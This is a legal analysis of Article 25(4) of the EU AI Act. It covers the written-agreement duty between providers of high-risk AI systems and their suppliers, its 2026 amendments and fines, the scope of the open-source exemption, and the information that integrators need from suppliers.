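# Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act: the written-agreement duty and its open-source exemption

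## What does Article 25(4) require, and of whom?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest requirements concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply parts for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 25 to its present form in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The written-agreement duty first applies on 2 December 2027, so no regulator or court has yet had a case under it.

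### Why a provider depends on its suppliers

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) set out two routes in Article 6 of the Act by which an AI system can become high-risk. The first depends on how the system is used. Annex III lists the sensitive areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democracy. The second concerns product safety. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, and that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

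Most of the obligations fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system (or has it developed) and then, under their own name, supplies it to others or starts using it. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These obligations apply to the system as a whole, so a provider whose hiring tool discriminates cannot meet them by blaming the language model it rents from another company.

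Few providers make every part of a high-risk system themselves. The company behind the hiring tool may rent a large language model through a cloud platform, adjust it with data from a specialist vendor and check the result with someone else's testing software. Such a company is an integrator, meaning the provider of a high-risk system that consists partly of other people's models, tools, data or services. It has to document and test parts that only its suppliers fully understand.

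The chains can be long. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) starts from a fairly simple one, in which an integrator builds on a general-purpose AI system that runs on a third company's general-purpose AI model. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be part of many different systems. The paper's example of a general-purpose AI system is Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT. The company that supplies the system may lack full information about the model, so an integrator that asks only that company may learn little.

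### The elements of the duty

Under the current wording, which the Commission's help site reproduces in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the agreement has two parties. One is the integrator, the provider of the high-risk system, which need not have built anything from scratch. Under Article 25(1), a company also becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general chatbot to sift job applications can become a provider this way.

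The other party is the third-party supplier, which can be any size and need not be an AI company. Article 25(4) does not specify whether the supplier must deal with the integrator directly, and most of the argument about the provision's scope comes from that gap. Both parties are required to make the agreement. If there is none, the integrator is in breach as well as the supplier, even if the supplier refused to sign.

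The list of things supplied is broad: AI systems, AI models, tools, services, components and processes. It covers inputs "used or integrated" in the integrator's system, so a labelling service or a testing tool can count even if it leaves no trace in the finished product. Recital 88, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading, with model training, retraining, testing and evaluation among its examples. The list does not name data sets, but Schnurr treats them as inputs, and a data set that shaped a model seems to be a component of the system or the product of a service.

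The agreement must specify the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance, none of which the Act defines. Information presumably means documents and test results, and technical access presumably means some way to probe the part, such as a test environment. "Capabilities" is the least clear term, but it might refer to functions the part must have, such as the ability to produce logs.

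Article 25(4) obliges the parties to *specify* information, technical access and other assistance by agreement, whereas Article 25(2) obliges a company to make them available. Read strictly, Article 25(4) is a duty to conclude a contract with certain content, and the supplier's duty to deliver arises from that contract. Schnurr reads the provision more directly, as requiring the supplier to provide whatever is necessary. The difference would matter if a supplier signed a proper agreement and then failed to perform it. The supplier would be in breach of contract on either reading, but plainly in breach of the AI Act only on Schnurr's.

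Two further phrases limit what an integrator can ask for. The assistance is to be based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a supplier does not have to explain its model's behaviour in ways that nobody in the field knows how to. The assistance is also meant to let the integrator "fully comply" with the AI Act, so an agreement that leaves the integrator unable to comply falls short. That purpose also limits what the supplier must provide. Schnurr concludes that a supplier may decline any request that the integrator cannot tie to a specific obligation under the Act, and the word "necessary" supports that conclusion.

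Article 25(5) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, not paragraph 4. The AI Act Service Desk nevertheless writes in its non-binding summary that parties must protect such information throughout. Suppliers under paragraph 4 have support from Recital 88, under which their assistance should not compromise their intellectual property rights or trade secrets. A recital can guide a court's interpretation, but it has less legal weight than an article.

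Article 25(2) covers a different relationship, between a system's original provider and whoever becomes its new provider under Article 25(1). The original provider must cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information, access and assistance, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

### Drafting history and the 2026 amendments

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such duty. A recital only called on suppliers of software, pre-trained models and data to cooperate with providers as appropriate. Parliament made cooperation an obligation in its negotiating position of June 2023, which included the written agreement as Article 28(2a). The final Act of 2024 kept the written-agreement duty as Article 25(4).

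The Digital Omnibus changed the first sentence of Article 25(4) only by adding "AI model" to the list of things supplied. Models were arguably covered already. The sentence that exempts open-source suppliers refers to components "other than general-purpose AI models", which makes sense only if such a model can be a component. Schnurr, who wrote before the amendment became law, also interpreted "components" as including models. For a company that sells access to a language model, the amendment rules out the argument that models aren't covered and probably changes little else. Its effect on open-source developers is more complicated.

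The recitals to the Omnibus give no reason for the addition and don't identify who wrote it. The words were most likely added between 18 February and 6 May. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) compiles national governments' remarks on a draft circulated on 18 February. The proposed amendments there go from Article 17 directly to Article 28, so the Council's draft did not yet amend Article 25. The negotiators reached their deal on 6 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026).

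The same amendment gave Article 25(2), but not Article 25(4), a list of minimum contents: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. An integrator who wants to know what a supplier's agreement must contain therefore still has only the four general nouns in Article 25(4).

### Whom the new fine reaches

The Omnibus added point (da) to Article 99(4), so a company that breaches the "obligations of providers and operators" under Article 25(2) and (4) can now be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2024 Act did not list Article 25 among the provisions that carry this fine. For small and medium-sized enterprises, and now also small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

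Article 3(8) of the Act, which the Omnibus left unchanged, defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. "Provider" means the provider of an AI system or of a general-purpose AI model. The fine can therefore apply to a company that offers a large language model, or to one that sells a complete AI system for use inside another. A company that sells only labelled data, or only testing software that is not itself an AI system, fits none of the six roles.

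A less obvious gap concerns narrow models. Suppose a firm licenses a small model that only transcribes speech, and an integrator builds it into an interview-scoring tool. Since July 2026, the firm has clearly counted as a supplier of an "AI model", so it owes a written agreement. But its model is not general-purpose, and a model alone is not an AI system, so under the Act's definitions the firm is not a provider and is not exposed to the fine.

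The phrase "providers and operators" is a weak basis for penalising the suppliers that Article 25(4) binds. One can argue that it covers them, because every provider is already an operator by definition, so the phrase is redundant unless "operators" adds somebody, most obviously those suppliers. The redundancy is a fair criticism of the drafting, but courts construe provisions that impose fines narrowly, and the legislators could have used "third party", which appears in the paragraph they were enforcing. The other routes to a penalty are also limited to operators. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for infringements "by operators", and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems, may fine only operators under its new powers in Article 75c.

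When a vendor that supplies only data or tools declines to sign, the authority can fine the integrator, which is clearly a provider, but probably cannot fine the vendor.

### When the duty applies

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union postponed a block of high-risk rules, including Article 25, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 25 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their connection to a regulated product (Annex I).

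Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. A provider that lawfully sold even one copy before that date may go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. An integrator in that position has no high-risk obligations yet, so its supplier has nothing to help with. Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

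The duty may shrink further for regulated products. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission is to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that can limit obligations in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the written-agreement duty, where the relevant product law already gives equal or better protection. Article 25 no longer applies to machinery, because the Omnibus moved machinery to the part of Annex I to which only a few of the Act's other provisions apply. The Commission must carry several AI Act requirements over into the machinery rules, including those on risk management, documentation and incident reporting, but it does not have to carry over the written-agreement duty.

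### Does every supplier count?

Taken literally, Article 25(4) binds everyone whose product ends up in a high-risk system, apart from exempt open-source suppliers. That includes the cloud platform that hosts the model and the company that trained it, even if the integrator has never dealt with that company. The literal reading is strangest for AI agents, which act with some autonomy and call on outside tools while they run. If an agent that screens job applicants looks something up through a search engine, the search engine's operator has unknowingly supplied a service used in a high-risk system. The open-source exemption doesn't help, because web services are often free to use but seldom carry an open-source licence.

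Schnurr would narrow the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the integrator *concerning the high-risk system*. He proposes this in a June 2026 issue paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other CERRE members supported the series with money or input. According to the paper, these companies bear no responsibility for its contents and the views are the author's own. However, Microsoft hosts other companies' models and sells Copilot, both of which appear in the paper as examples of inputs to high-risk systems, and would gain from a narrow duty.

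The argument for the narrow reading is mainly practical. Nobody can sign an agreement with a company they cannot identify, and an integrator that builds on a system of several agents, each with its own model and data sources, may be unable to identify every supplier. Suppliers, in turn, do not know where their products end up. If the duty applied to them anyway, Schnurr argues, requirements written for high-risk systems would spread through the general market for digital services, although the Act is designed to match obligations to risk. Some suppliers might then keep their products out of high-risk uses such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

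Schnurr proposes a chain of agreements instead of separate ones between the integrator and every supplier. The integrator would contract with the suppliers it already deals with, and each of those would obtain what it needs from its own suppliers. Recital 88 offers slight support for this, since it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which suggests that the integrator must have actively built them in. But Schnurr also grants that the wording of Article 25(4) favours direct agreements between the integrator and each supplier, and that it mostly does not address the links further up. With a chain, a model developer two steps away would owe the integrator nothing under the Act, and whether information reached the integrator would depend on what the companies in between had negotiated.

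The phrase "concerning that system" may limit which suppliers the duty covers. Many integrators rent a model through a self-service account, on the same terms as every other customer, so their direct contract with the supplier does not concern any particular system. If that puts the supplier outside the duty, a supplier can avoid the duty by never asking what its customers build.

Schnurr would go further and let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms of service. The clause would be evidence that the supplier never entered into a contract about a high-risk system. But a supplier that already has a contract concerning the system could not rely on the clause if it had marketed its product for high-risk uses, or if the circumstances showed that it knew of the use and had accepted it. Once the duty applies to a supplier, the parties could not waive it, although they could agree on its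 scope and how to fulfil it.

Article 25(4) contains no opt-out, as Schnurr acknowledges. The July 2026 amendment rewrote Article 25(2) and the first part of Article 25(4) together. It restated the original provider's opt-out in Article 25(2) but put nothing comparable in Article 25(4), so the omission is probably not an oversight.

The open-source exemption also counts against the direct-contract reading. A developer who publishes a tool for anyone to download usually has no contract about anyone's hiring software. If only suppliers with such a contract owed the duty, these developers would hardly need an exemption, and legislators would have had little reason to withhold it from publishers of general-purpose AI models. The exemption makes most sense if the duty otherwise extends to suppliers who have never dealt with the integrator.

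So the text better supports the broad reading, though Schnurr is right that nobody can fully comply with the duty on that reading. A court could make the duty more workable without inventing an opt-out, for instance by holding that a supplier is in breach only if it refuses to agree after an integrator has approached it. Disclaimers would still have some effect, because Article 25(4) does not oblige a company to sell to makers of high-risk systems, and a company that forbids such use in its terms can enforce the ban under the contract. The integrator would then have to find another supplier, rather than keep the product and go without the information.

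The Commission has a mandate under Article 96 to issue guidelines on applying Article 25, and it could use them to take a position on these questions. Such guidelines are not binding. As the Commission notes in its draft on classification, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

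## Which open-source suppliers are exempt?

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, accessible to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who maintains a text-processing library under such a licence therefore doesn't need a written agreement with the company whose hiring tool uses it, but a company that supplies a large language model for the tool does, even if the model has the same licence.

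### Public access and the kinds of thing covered

Recital 89 ties the exemption to the particular items under an open licence, so a company can be exempt for its open library but still bound by the duty for the paid service it sells alongside. The literal wording of Article 25(4) exempts suppliers. Without the recital's limit, a company that had published one open tool would escape the duty for everything else it sold.

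The Act doesn't define "accessible to the public". A supplier that builds a version for one customer has presumably not made it public, even under a standard open-source licence. Requiring users to sign up is probably compatible with public access. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret access as anyone's right to obtain a model freely, but allow reasonable security measures such as checking users' identities.

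Under Recital 103, "components" include software and data, models, tools, services and processes, so a data set under an open licence qualifies. The inclusion of services is odd, because an open-source licence covers the code behind a service and not the work of running it. A firm that runs someone else's open-source program for paying customers is selling a service with no such licence, so it needs a written agreement, while the people who wrote the program remain exempt.

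### What makes a licence free and open-source

The Act does not formally define a free and open-source licence (Hartnett, 2024, *Thought Leadership*). Recital 102 comes closest to a definition, under which users must be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the software, data or model. The licence may require them to credit the original provider and to redistribute the work under the same or comparable terms.

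Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify as open-source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, or requires a commercial licence for particular uses. It may include some restrictions on use for safety reasons, if these are proportionate to a significant risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

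The Commission wrote these tests for Articles 53(2) and 54(6), which relieve providers of open general-purpose models of certain obligations, not for Article 25(4). The licence tests can still mostly be applied to Article 25(4), because all three provisions use the phrase "free and open-source licence" and the guidelines draw on Recital 102, which covers software and data as well as models. The drafting history adds slight support for giving the phrase one meaning throughout. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) reproduces an earlier version of Recital 89 that referred to a "free and open licence", whereas the final version uses the same term as the other provisions.

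A developer that publishes a library free only to companies with fewer than a million users isn't exempt, even though a small integrator can lawfully use the library without paying.

To qualify for the exemption in Article 53(2), a provider must also publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. Article 25(4) has no such requirement, so the publisher of a narrow model can qualify for its exemption without explaining anything about the model.

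Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its own enforcement on them. National authorities will supervise many of the high-risk systems covered by Article 25(4), and they might take a different view. The Commission could settle the point in its guidelines on Article 25, which were planned for 2026 according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

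Under Recital 103, a component loses the Act's open-source exceptions if its supplier charges for it or monetises it in another way, for example through technical support or by using personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Transactions between microenterprises are exempt from this rule, and putting a component in an open repository doesn't by itself count as monetisation. Article 25(4) doesn't mention money, but the recital applies to the whole Act and a court would probably use it to interpret the exemption.

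Read strictly, the recital would deny the exemption to a developer who gives away a library and sells optional support, which is a common way to fund open-source work. Under the more lenient guidelines, support counts as monetisation only if users have to buy it. inno3's *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by a French consultancy, still finds the line unclear for companies that mix free and paid products. For Article 25(4), a sensible solution would be to keep the library exempt but require a separate agreement for any support an integrator buys. The usual reason for the exemption doesn't apply to that support, because the developer has a known, paying customer.

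### Open general-purpose models

The exemption never covers a general-purpose AI model, however open its licence. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The large language models that an integrator is likely to build on meet this test.

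The exclusion also applies to some people the legislators probably didn't have in mind. Suppose a hobbyist takes an open language model, trains it a little further on job applications and publishes the result. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The hobbyist used far less, and so has none of the obligations of a model provider. But Article 25(4) depends on what a supplier publishes, and the hobbyist's model is still general-purpose. If a high-risk system uses it, the hobbyist needs a written agreement with that system's provider. It would be reasonable to limit that agreement to the extra training, as Recital 109 does for the documentation duties of those who modify models.

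Article 53 does exempt providers of some open general-purpose models from two other duties. These are to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, under Article 53(1)(a), and information for companies that intend to build on the model, under Article 53(1)(b). Under Article 53(2), neither duty applies if the model has a suitable licence and the provider publishes the weights and the information on architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. All providers of general-purpose models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

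The provider of an open language model below that level may therefore owe no standard documentation to the companies that build on it, yet owe a written agreement to any of them that makes a high-risk system. These rules seem to conflict, because legislators excused the provider from explaining its model but still required it to agree on whatever information a high-risk integrator needs. The reason for the excuse is that Recital 102 already treats a model with public weights, architecture and usage information as highly transparent.

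Legally, though, the two rules are compatible. Article 53(2) removes two obligations and does not affect the rest of the Act. The information required by Article 53(1)(b) is general and meant for everyone who builds on the model, including makers of systems that are not high-risk, such as spam filters. The written agreement is only for integrators of high-risk systems and can be specific to their needs. The exclusion of general-purpose AI models is unlikely to be a drafting error, since it appears once in Article 25(4) and twice in Recital 89.

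No reason is given there for the division, but Recital 104 suggests a plausible one, which is that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. Legislators relied on this reason to keep the copyright-policy and training-summary duties for open-source models. It applies at least as well when an integrator has to check a hiring tool for discrimination, so the division was probably deliberate.

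It is less clear that the legislators considered how such an agreement would come about. Anyone can download open weights from a public repository, often without giving a name, and the developer may never learn that a hiring company has done so. The open-source licence is in writing, but it only grants permissions and doesn't specify what information or technical access an integrator will get, so it can't serve as the agreement.

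The developer could publish standing terms next to the model, listing the documents, test results and contact point available to makers of high-risk systems. An integrator could then accept those terms in writing. This would take the developer little effort and would probably be enough for integrators with ordinary needs. Without such terms, the integrator has to write to the developer and may not get an answer. Article 25(4) does not require the developer to help for free. But on a strict reading of Recital 103, charging for help could count as monetisation, and the developer could lose its relief under Article 53(2). Developers would therefore benefit if the Commission's more lenient view prevailed.

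On Schnurr's narrower reading of the duty, an anonymous download creates no obligation at all, because there is no contract about the high-risk system.

### Narrow models after the 2026 amendment

The July 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the duty but not to the exemption, which still lists only tools, services, processes and components. It is therefore debatable whether someone who publishes a narrow model, such as one that only extracts names and dates from CVs, is still exempt.

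The argument against reading the exemption to cover AI models is that the duty now lists models separately from components, which suggests that they are different things, and the exemption mentions only components. Parliament and the Council re-enacted the duty and the exemption together, so they could have added "AI model" to the exemption but did not. Courts also tend to read exceptions narrowly.

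The argument in favour starts from the exemption's wording, which treats models as components by excluding general-purpose ones. Recital 103 expressly counts models among open-source components, and Recital 97 calls AI models "essential components of AI systems". The lists in Article 25(4) don't match because nobody harmonised them. The next subparagraph, on voluntary model terms, also leaves out AI systems and AI models, and it would be strange to conclude that the AI Office may not write such terms for the supply of AI models.

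The amending regulation's purpose also supports the second reading. The regulation was meant to simplify the Act and reduce the burden of complying with it. Removing an exemption from open-source developers would have been a significant change in the opposite direction, and a recital would probably have mentioned it. The second reading is clearly better, so publishers of narrow open models should still be exempt.

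The Act doesn't define "model" in general, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* observes. inno3 infers that a model consists of its architecture, its parameters and the code needed to run it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) illustrates why such boundaries can matter with the case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that faced privacy complaints. Clearview argued that its algorithm was neutral because it was separate from its database of faces. For Article 25(4), the important boundary is between narrow and general-purpose models. The boundary between a narrow model and other software matters little if both are components.

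### Open-source AI systems

It is harder to say whether the exemption covers a complete AI system. The exemption has never listed "AI system", although the duty has since 2024, so the omission isn't a side effect of the amendment. The exemption also has a phrase that presupposes that models are components, but no such phrase for systems. However, Recital 85 says that general-purpose AI systems may be "components of other high-risk AI systems", and a system built into a larger one is a component of it in the ordinary sense.

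Many suppliers may not need the Article 25(4) exemption, because Article 2(12) already excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. This exclusion doesn't apply if someone places the systems on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or if they fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency duties, for instance for chatbots). Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exclusion surprisingly limited. inno3 calls it largely formal, because the low-risk systems that benefit would have no obligations under the Act anyway, and Osborne (2025) makes the same point in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*.

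A program that sorts documents by topic is a low-risk system, but if an integrator builds it into a hiring tool, Article 25(4) requires its supplier to have a written agreement with the integrator. If the program is open source, Article 2(12) arguably removes that obligation, because the supplier would owe it solely for supplying a system that Article 2(12) places outside the Act. The opposing argument is that Article 25(4) regulates the hiring tool, to which the Act plainly applies, but the supplier's argument is stronger.

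That leaves open-source systems with transparency duties, mainly chatbots, whose publishers can claim the exemption only if the systems count as "components". Treating them as components creates a risk of evasion. Under Recital 97, a model becomes part of an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A company could therefore put a simple chat window around its language model, publish the package and claim the exemption that it can't get for the model alone. But under the guidelines, a provider that integrates its own general-purpose model into its own system and markets the system has also placed the model on the market, so the chat window can be exempt while the model is not. With that limit, it makes sense to treat open-source systems as components, though the text supports this less firmly than it supports treating narrow models as components.

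### The parts of a recruitment tool

The table classifies five parts that an integrator might use in a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The five include the same language model obtained in two ways.

| Part | Supplier | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight language model, downloaded | Model developer | No | It is a general-purpose AI model |
| The same model, rented through a cloud platform's API | Cloud platform | No | The platform sells a service without an open-source licence |
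| Open-source text-processing library | Maintainers | Yes | It is a public tool, provided they don't monetise it |
| Open CV-parsing model | Publisher | Probably | A narrow model is still a component |
| Purchased data set of past applications | Data vendor | No | The vendor sells it and doesn't make it public |

An API (application programming interface) lets the integrator's software send text to a model on the platform's servers. Renting the model this way gives the integrator an identifiable company to contract with. But the developer is still under the duty, at least on the broad reading, so the integrator may need separate agreements with the platform and the developer for the same model.

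The CV parser is the least certain entry. A model that only fills in a form with names, dates and job titles is narrow, and inno3 notes that a model limited to a task like transcription isn't general-purpose even if its developer trained it with large-scale techniques. But many developers now make such tools by adapting a language model. If the parser can still write essays and answer questions, it is a general-purpose model and its publisher isn't exempt. An integrator may have to ask how the publisher made the parser before knowing whether the publisher must cooperate.

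If the integrator replaced the purchased data with an open data set, it would avoid paying for the data but would no longer be entitled to a written agreement.

### Should open-source suppliers be exempt?

People who work with open-source software are the exemption's main supporters. Osborne, writing for Linux Foundation Europe, welcomes the Act's open-source exemptions as recognition of what open source contributes to research, innovation and growth, but warns developers that the exemptions are not "blank cheques". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants rules that neither favour nor penalise open-source business models. It worries that the Act's complexity will most burden projects built by individual contributors with no company behind them.

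The case for the exemption is strongest for those contributors. The maintainers of a popular library may be a handful of people working in their spare time, with no customer list and no lawyer. If every integrator could demand an agreement from them, they would receive hundreds of requests, and some would sooner withdraw their work or ban its use in high-risk systems. inno3 gives the example of a developer who publishes an image classifier for general use, which a company then builds into a medical device. That company is in a much better position than the developer to take responsibility for the result.

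The exemption removes the supplier's obligation but doesn't reduce the integrator's. The maker of the recruitment tool must document and test its system to the same standard whether the CV parser came from a vendor or a volunteer. It can inspect a library's source code, but a trained model's weights are far less informative and don't show whose CVs the developer trained it on.

Hartnett reports a related criticism from the researchers Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who argue that a licence alone no longer shows that a model is open, and that companies wanting to avoid documentation and scrutiny will exploit a definition based on licences. inno3 makes a similar complaint about "open washing", and names LLaMA and Mistral 7B-Instruct as models presented as open despite restrictive terms. These criticisms of the Act's general approach have less force against Article 25(4), which denies the exemption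 to general-purpose models whatever their licence, but they do apply to narrow models and data sets. For example, a company can publish a CV parser under a fully open-source licence without disclosing how it built the parser, and still have no duty to the integrator under Article 25(4).

Legislators anticipated the loss of information, and Recital 89 encourages exempt developers to publish model cards and data sheets. These are short standard documents on how a model or data set was made, what it is for and where it fails. Osborne notes that many open-source developers already publish them. The practice suits volunteers because one public document serves every user. But the recital doesn't require it, and an integrator whose supplier publishes nothing has no remedy under Article 25(4). The integrator can still choose a better-documented component or pay someone to examine the one it has.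 These options are reasonable for a library with several substitutes, but less helpful when only one open model does the job well.

The exemption also only loosely matches its purpose, because it doesn't depend on the supplier's resources. A large company that gives away a CV parser to build its reputation may be exempt, while a two-person firm that sells labelled data is not. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and inno3 thinks the monetisation rule in Recital 103 echoes that approach. A similar test in Article 25(4) itself would have protected the volunteers and exempted fewer companies.

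## What information do integrators need, and where do they go without it?

Article 25(4) entitles integrators to the "necessary" information but doesn't list what that includes. Schnurr proposes that suppliers provide at least everything relevant to compliance that the integrator can't reasonably find out itself. The amount varies by obligation. For example, an integrator can measure the accuracy of its finished system, but it can't determine by testing what data a supplier used to train a model.

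### What each obligation requires from suppliers

Schnurr suggests what information suppliers may need to share for six of the integrator's obligations. He offers these categories of information as a basis for discussion, and they have no official status. The middle column of the table summarises them, and the last column gives examples of what an integrator can usually establish without help.

| Obligation | What suppliers may need to share | What the integrator can find out itself |
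|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The part's intended purpose, risks already identified, measures against them, scope of testing | Risks of the finished system in its actual use |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Type and content of the data, quality checks, bias corrections, known gaps | Quality of its own data |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Which logs the part generates, and access to them | What it sent to the part and what came back |
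| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Performance and how it varies, causes of deterioration, test methods, known faults and vulnerabilities | Performance of the finished system |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Significant changes, newly found risks, patches | Complaints and results from its own customers |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Incidents in other systems with the same part, corrective measures, recalls | What happened in its own system |

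The list is incomplete. Schnurr says technical documentation, instructions for users, human oversight and corrective action need similar treatment. Technical documentation matters most, because much of the suppliers' information ends up there. The documentation must state, for instance, how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people it will be used on.

He also suggests that an integrator may ask more about the parts that have more influence on the system's risks. In a hiring tool, it could ask detailed questions about the language model that scores candidates, but only a few about the library that extracts text from their CVs. This is sensible, but an integrator sometimes needs the information to judge how much influence a part has. A library that garbles CVs with unusual layouts could put some candidates at a serious disadvantage, and the integrator might not suspect it.

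### What testing can and cannot show

An integrator that makes a hiring tool can test it with pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's name, or in a career break, and compare the scores. This requires access to the model but no documents from the supplier. The test can show that the tool treats some candidates worse, but not why, and it covers only the differences the integrator thought of. If the supplier knows that its model was trained on very little Maltese, it can warn the integrator before the tool rejects Maltese applicants for that reason. Schnurr similarly argues that an integrator can test the final system's accuracy independently, but that the supplier's own results help it find the triggers and causes of failures.

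Integrators depend on suppliers most under Article 10, which requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases and gaps in the data. If a supplier trained the model, the supplier has the records of that data.

It is debatable how much of this an integrator must know about somebody else's model. In the version of Article 10(6) that the European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted in 2026, the data rules apply only to the testing data if developing a system doesn't involve training AI models. An integrator that takes a finished language model and trains nothing could argue that this applies to it, and that it therefore hardly needs the supplier's training records for Article 10. The objection is that the finished system still relies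 on a trained model, and a company could escape the data rules by buying the model instead of making it. Schnurr's categories rest on the assumption that the supplier's training data matters, and this reading fits the purpose of Article 10 better. Even so, nobody chose the training data of a large language model to be representative of job applicants, so an integrator can probably expect at most a description of the data and its known gaps, plus the results of bias tests.

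The 2026 amendment also affects those bias tests, which may require sensitive data such as people's ethnic origin. The new Article 4a allows suppliers of AI models, as well as providers of high-risk systems, to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but forbids them to pass it to anyone else. A supplier can therefore share its results but not the sensitive records behind them, and the integrator cannot repeat the test on the same people.

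Integrators that fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) also need to know whether their changes caused any discrimination by the resulting model. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) proposes a right to run the same inputs through the original model and compare the outputs. This would work well as long as the original is available, but an integrator that rents the model can't count on that.

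A high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The integrator may therefore not need a second set of evidence, but it still has to hear about vulnerabilities in the parts it uses. Schnurr recommends agreed channels for such reports, because attackers could exploit the same information.

Once the product is on the market, the integrator also needs information it cannot know to ask for. If a supplier updates the model behind an online service, a hiring tool that uses the service may rank candidates differently even though the integrator has changed nothing. Schnurr therefore wants suppliers to report significant changes and new risks without being asked. That requires them to stay in contact with every integrator, which is much harder for a vendor with a million customers than for one with ten.

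Integrators need information more urgently after a serious incident. Article 73 requires them to report the incident to the authorities and investigate it, but doesn't require their suppliers to help. As Schnurr points out, suppliers must help only as far as Article 25(4) requires. Their help could be decisive, because a supplier may already know that the same model has failed in another company's product.

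### Suppliers the integrator cannot reach

A company often cannot see the whole chain it belongs to. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) called the limit of what it can see the "accountability horizon". Schnurr uses the same term and describes three typical chains. The simplest is the Copilot example, in which the integrator has no contract with the developer of the underlying model.

In the next chain, the integrator rents a model through a cloud platform, fine-tunes it with data from a specialist vendor and connects it to outside sources that the system searches before it answers. The integrator has a contract with the platform, which may not know how the developer trained the model. The integrator may fine-tune the model only once, while the outside sources change every day, so a description of those sources that was correct at signing may soon be out of date.

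According to CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), the Act barely addresses platforms that host large numbers of models, although they could be key to sharing information. For example, a platform could collect each developer's documentation once and give it to every customer who rents the model.

Platforms and other operators of online models also hold many of the logs. An integrator can record what it sends to a model and what comes back, but the operator may have further records, such as which version of the model answered or whether a safety filter intervened. Article 19 only requires providers to keep logs under their control, so an integrator doesn't breach it by not having the operator's. But it may need those logs to explain why its tool rejected someone. Schnurr suggests that suppliers should at least disclose which logs exist, and share the relevant ones when the integrator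 suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring.

Schnurr's most complicated chain involves AI agents, such as a financial adviser made up of separate agents for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk evaluation. Each agent may run on a different model, and together they may behave in ways that none of them would alone. Even complete documentation for every model would therefore not describe the risks of the whole system, so somebody has to test the agents together.

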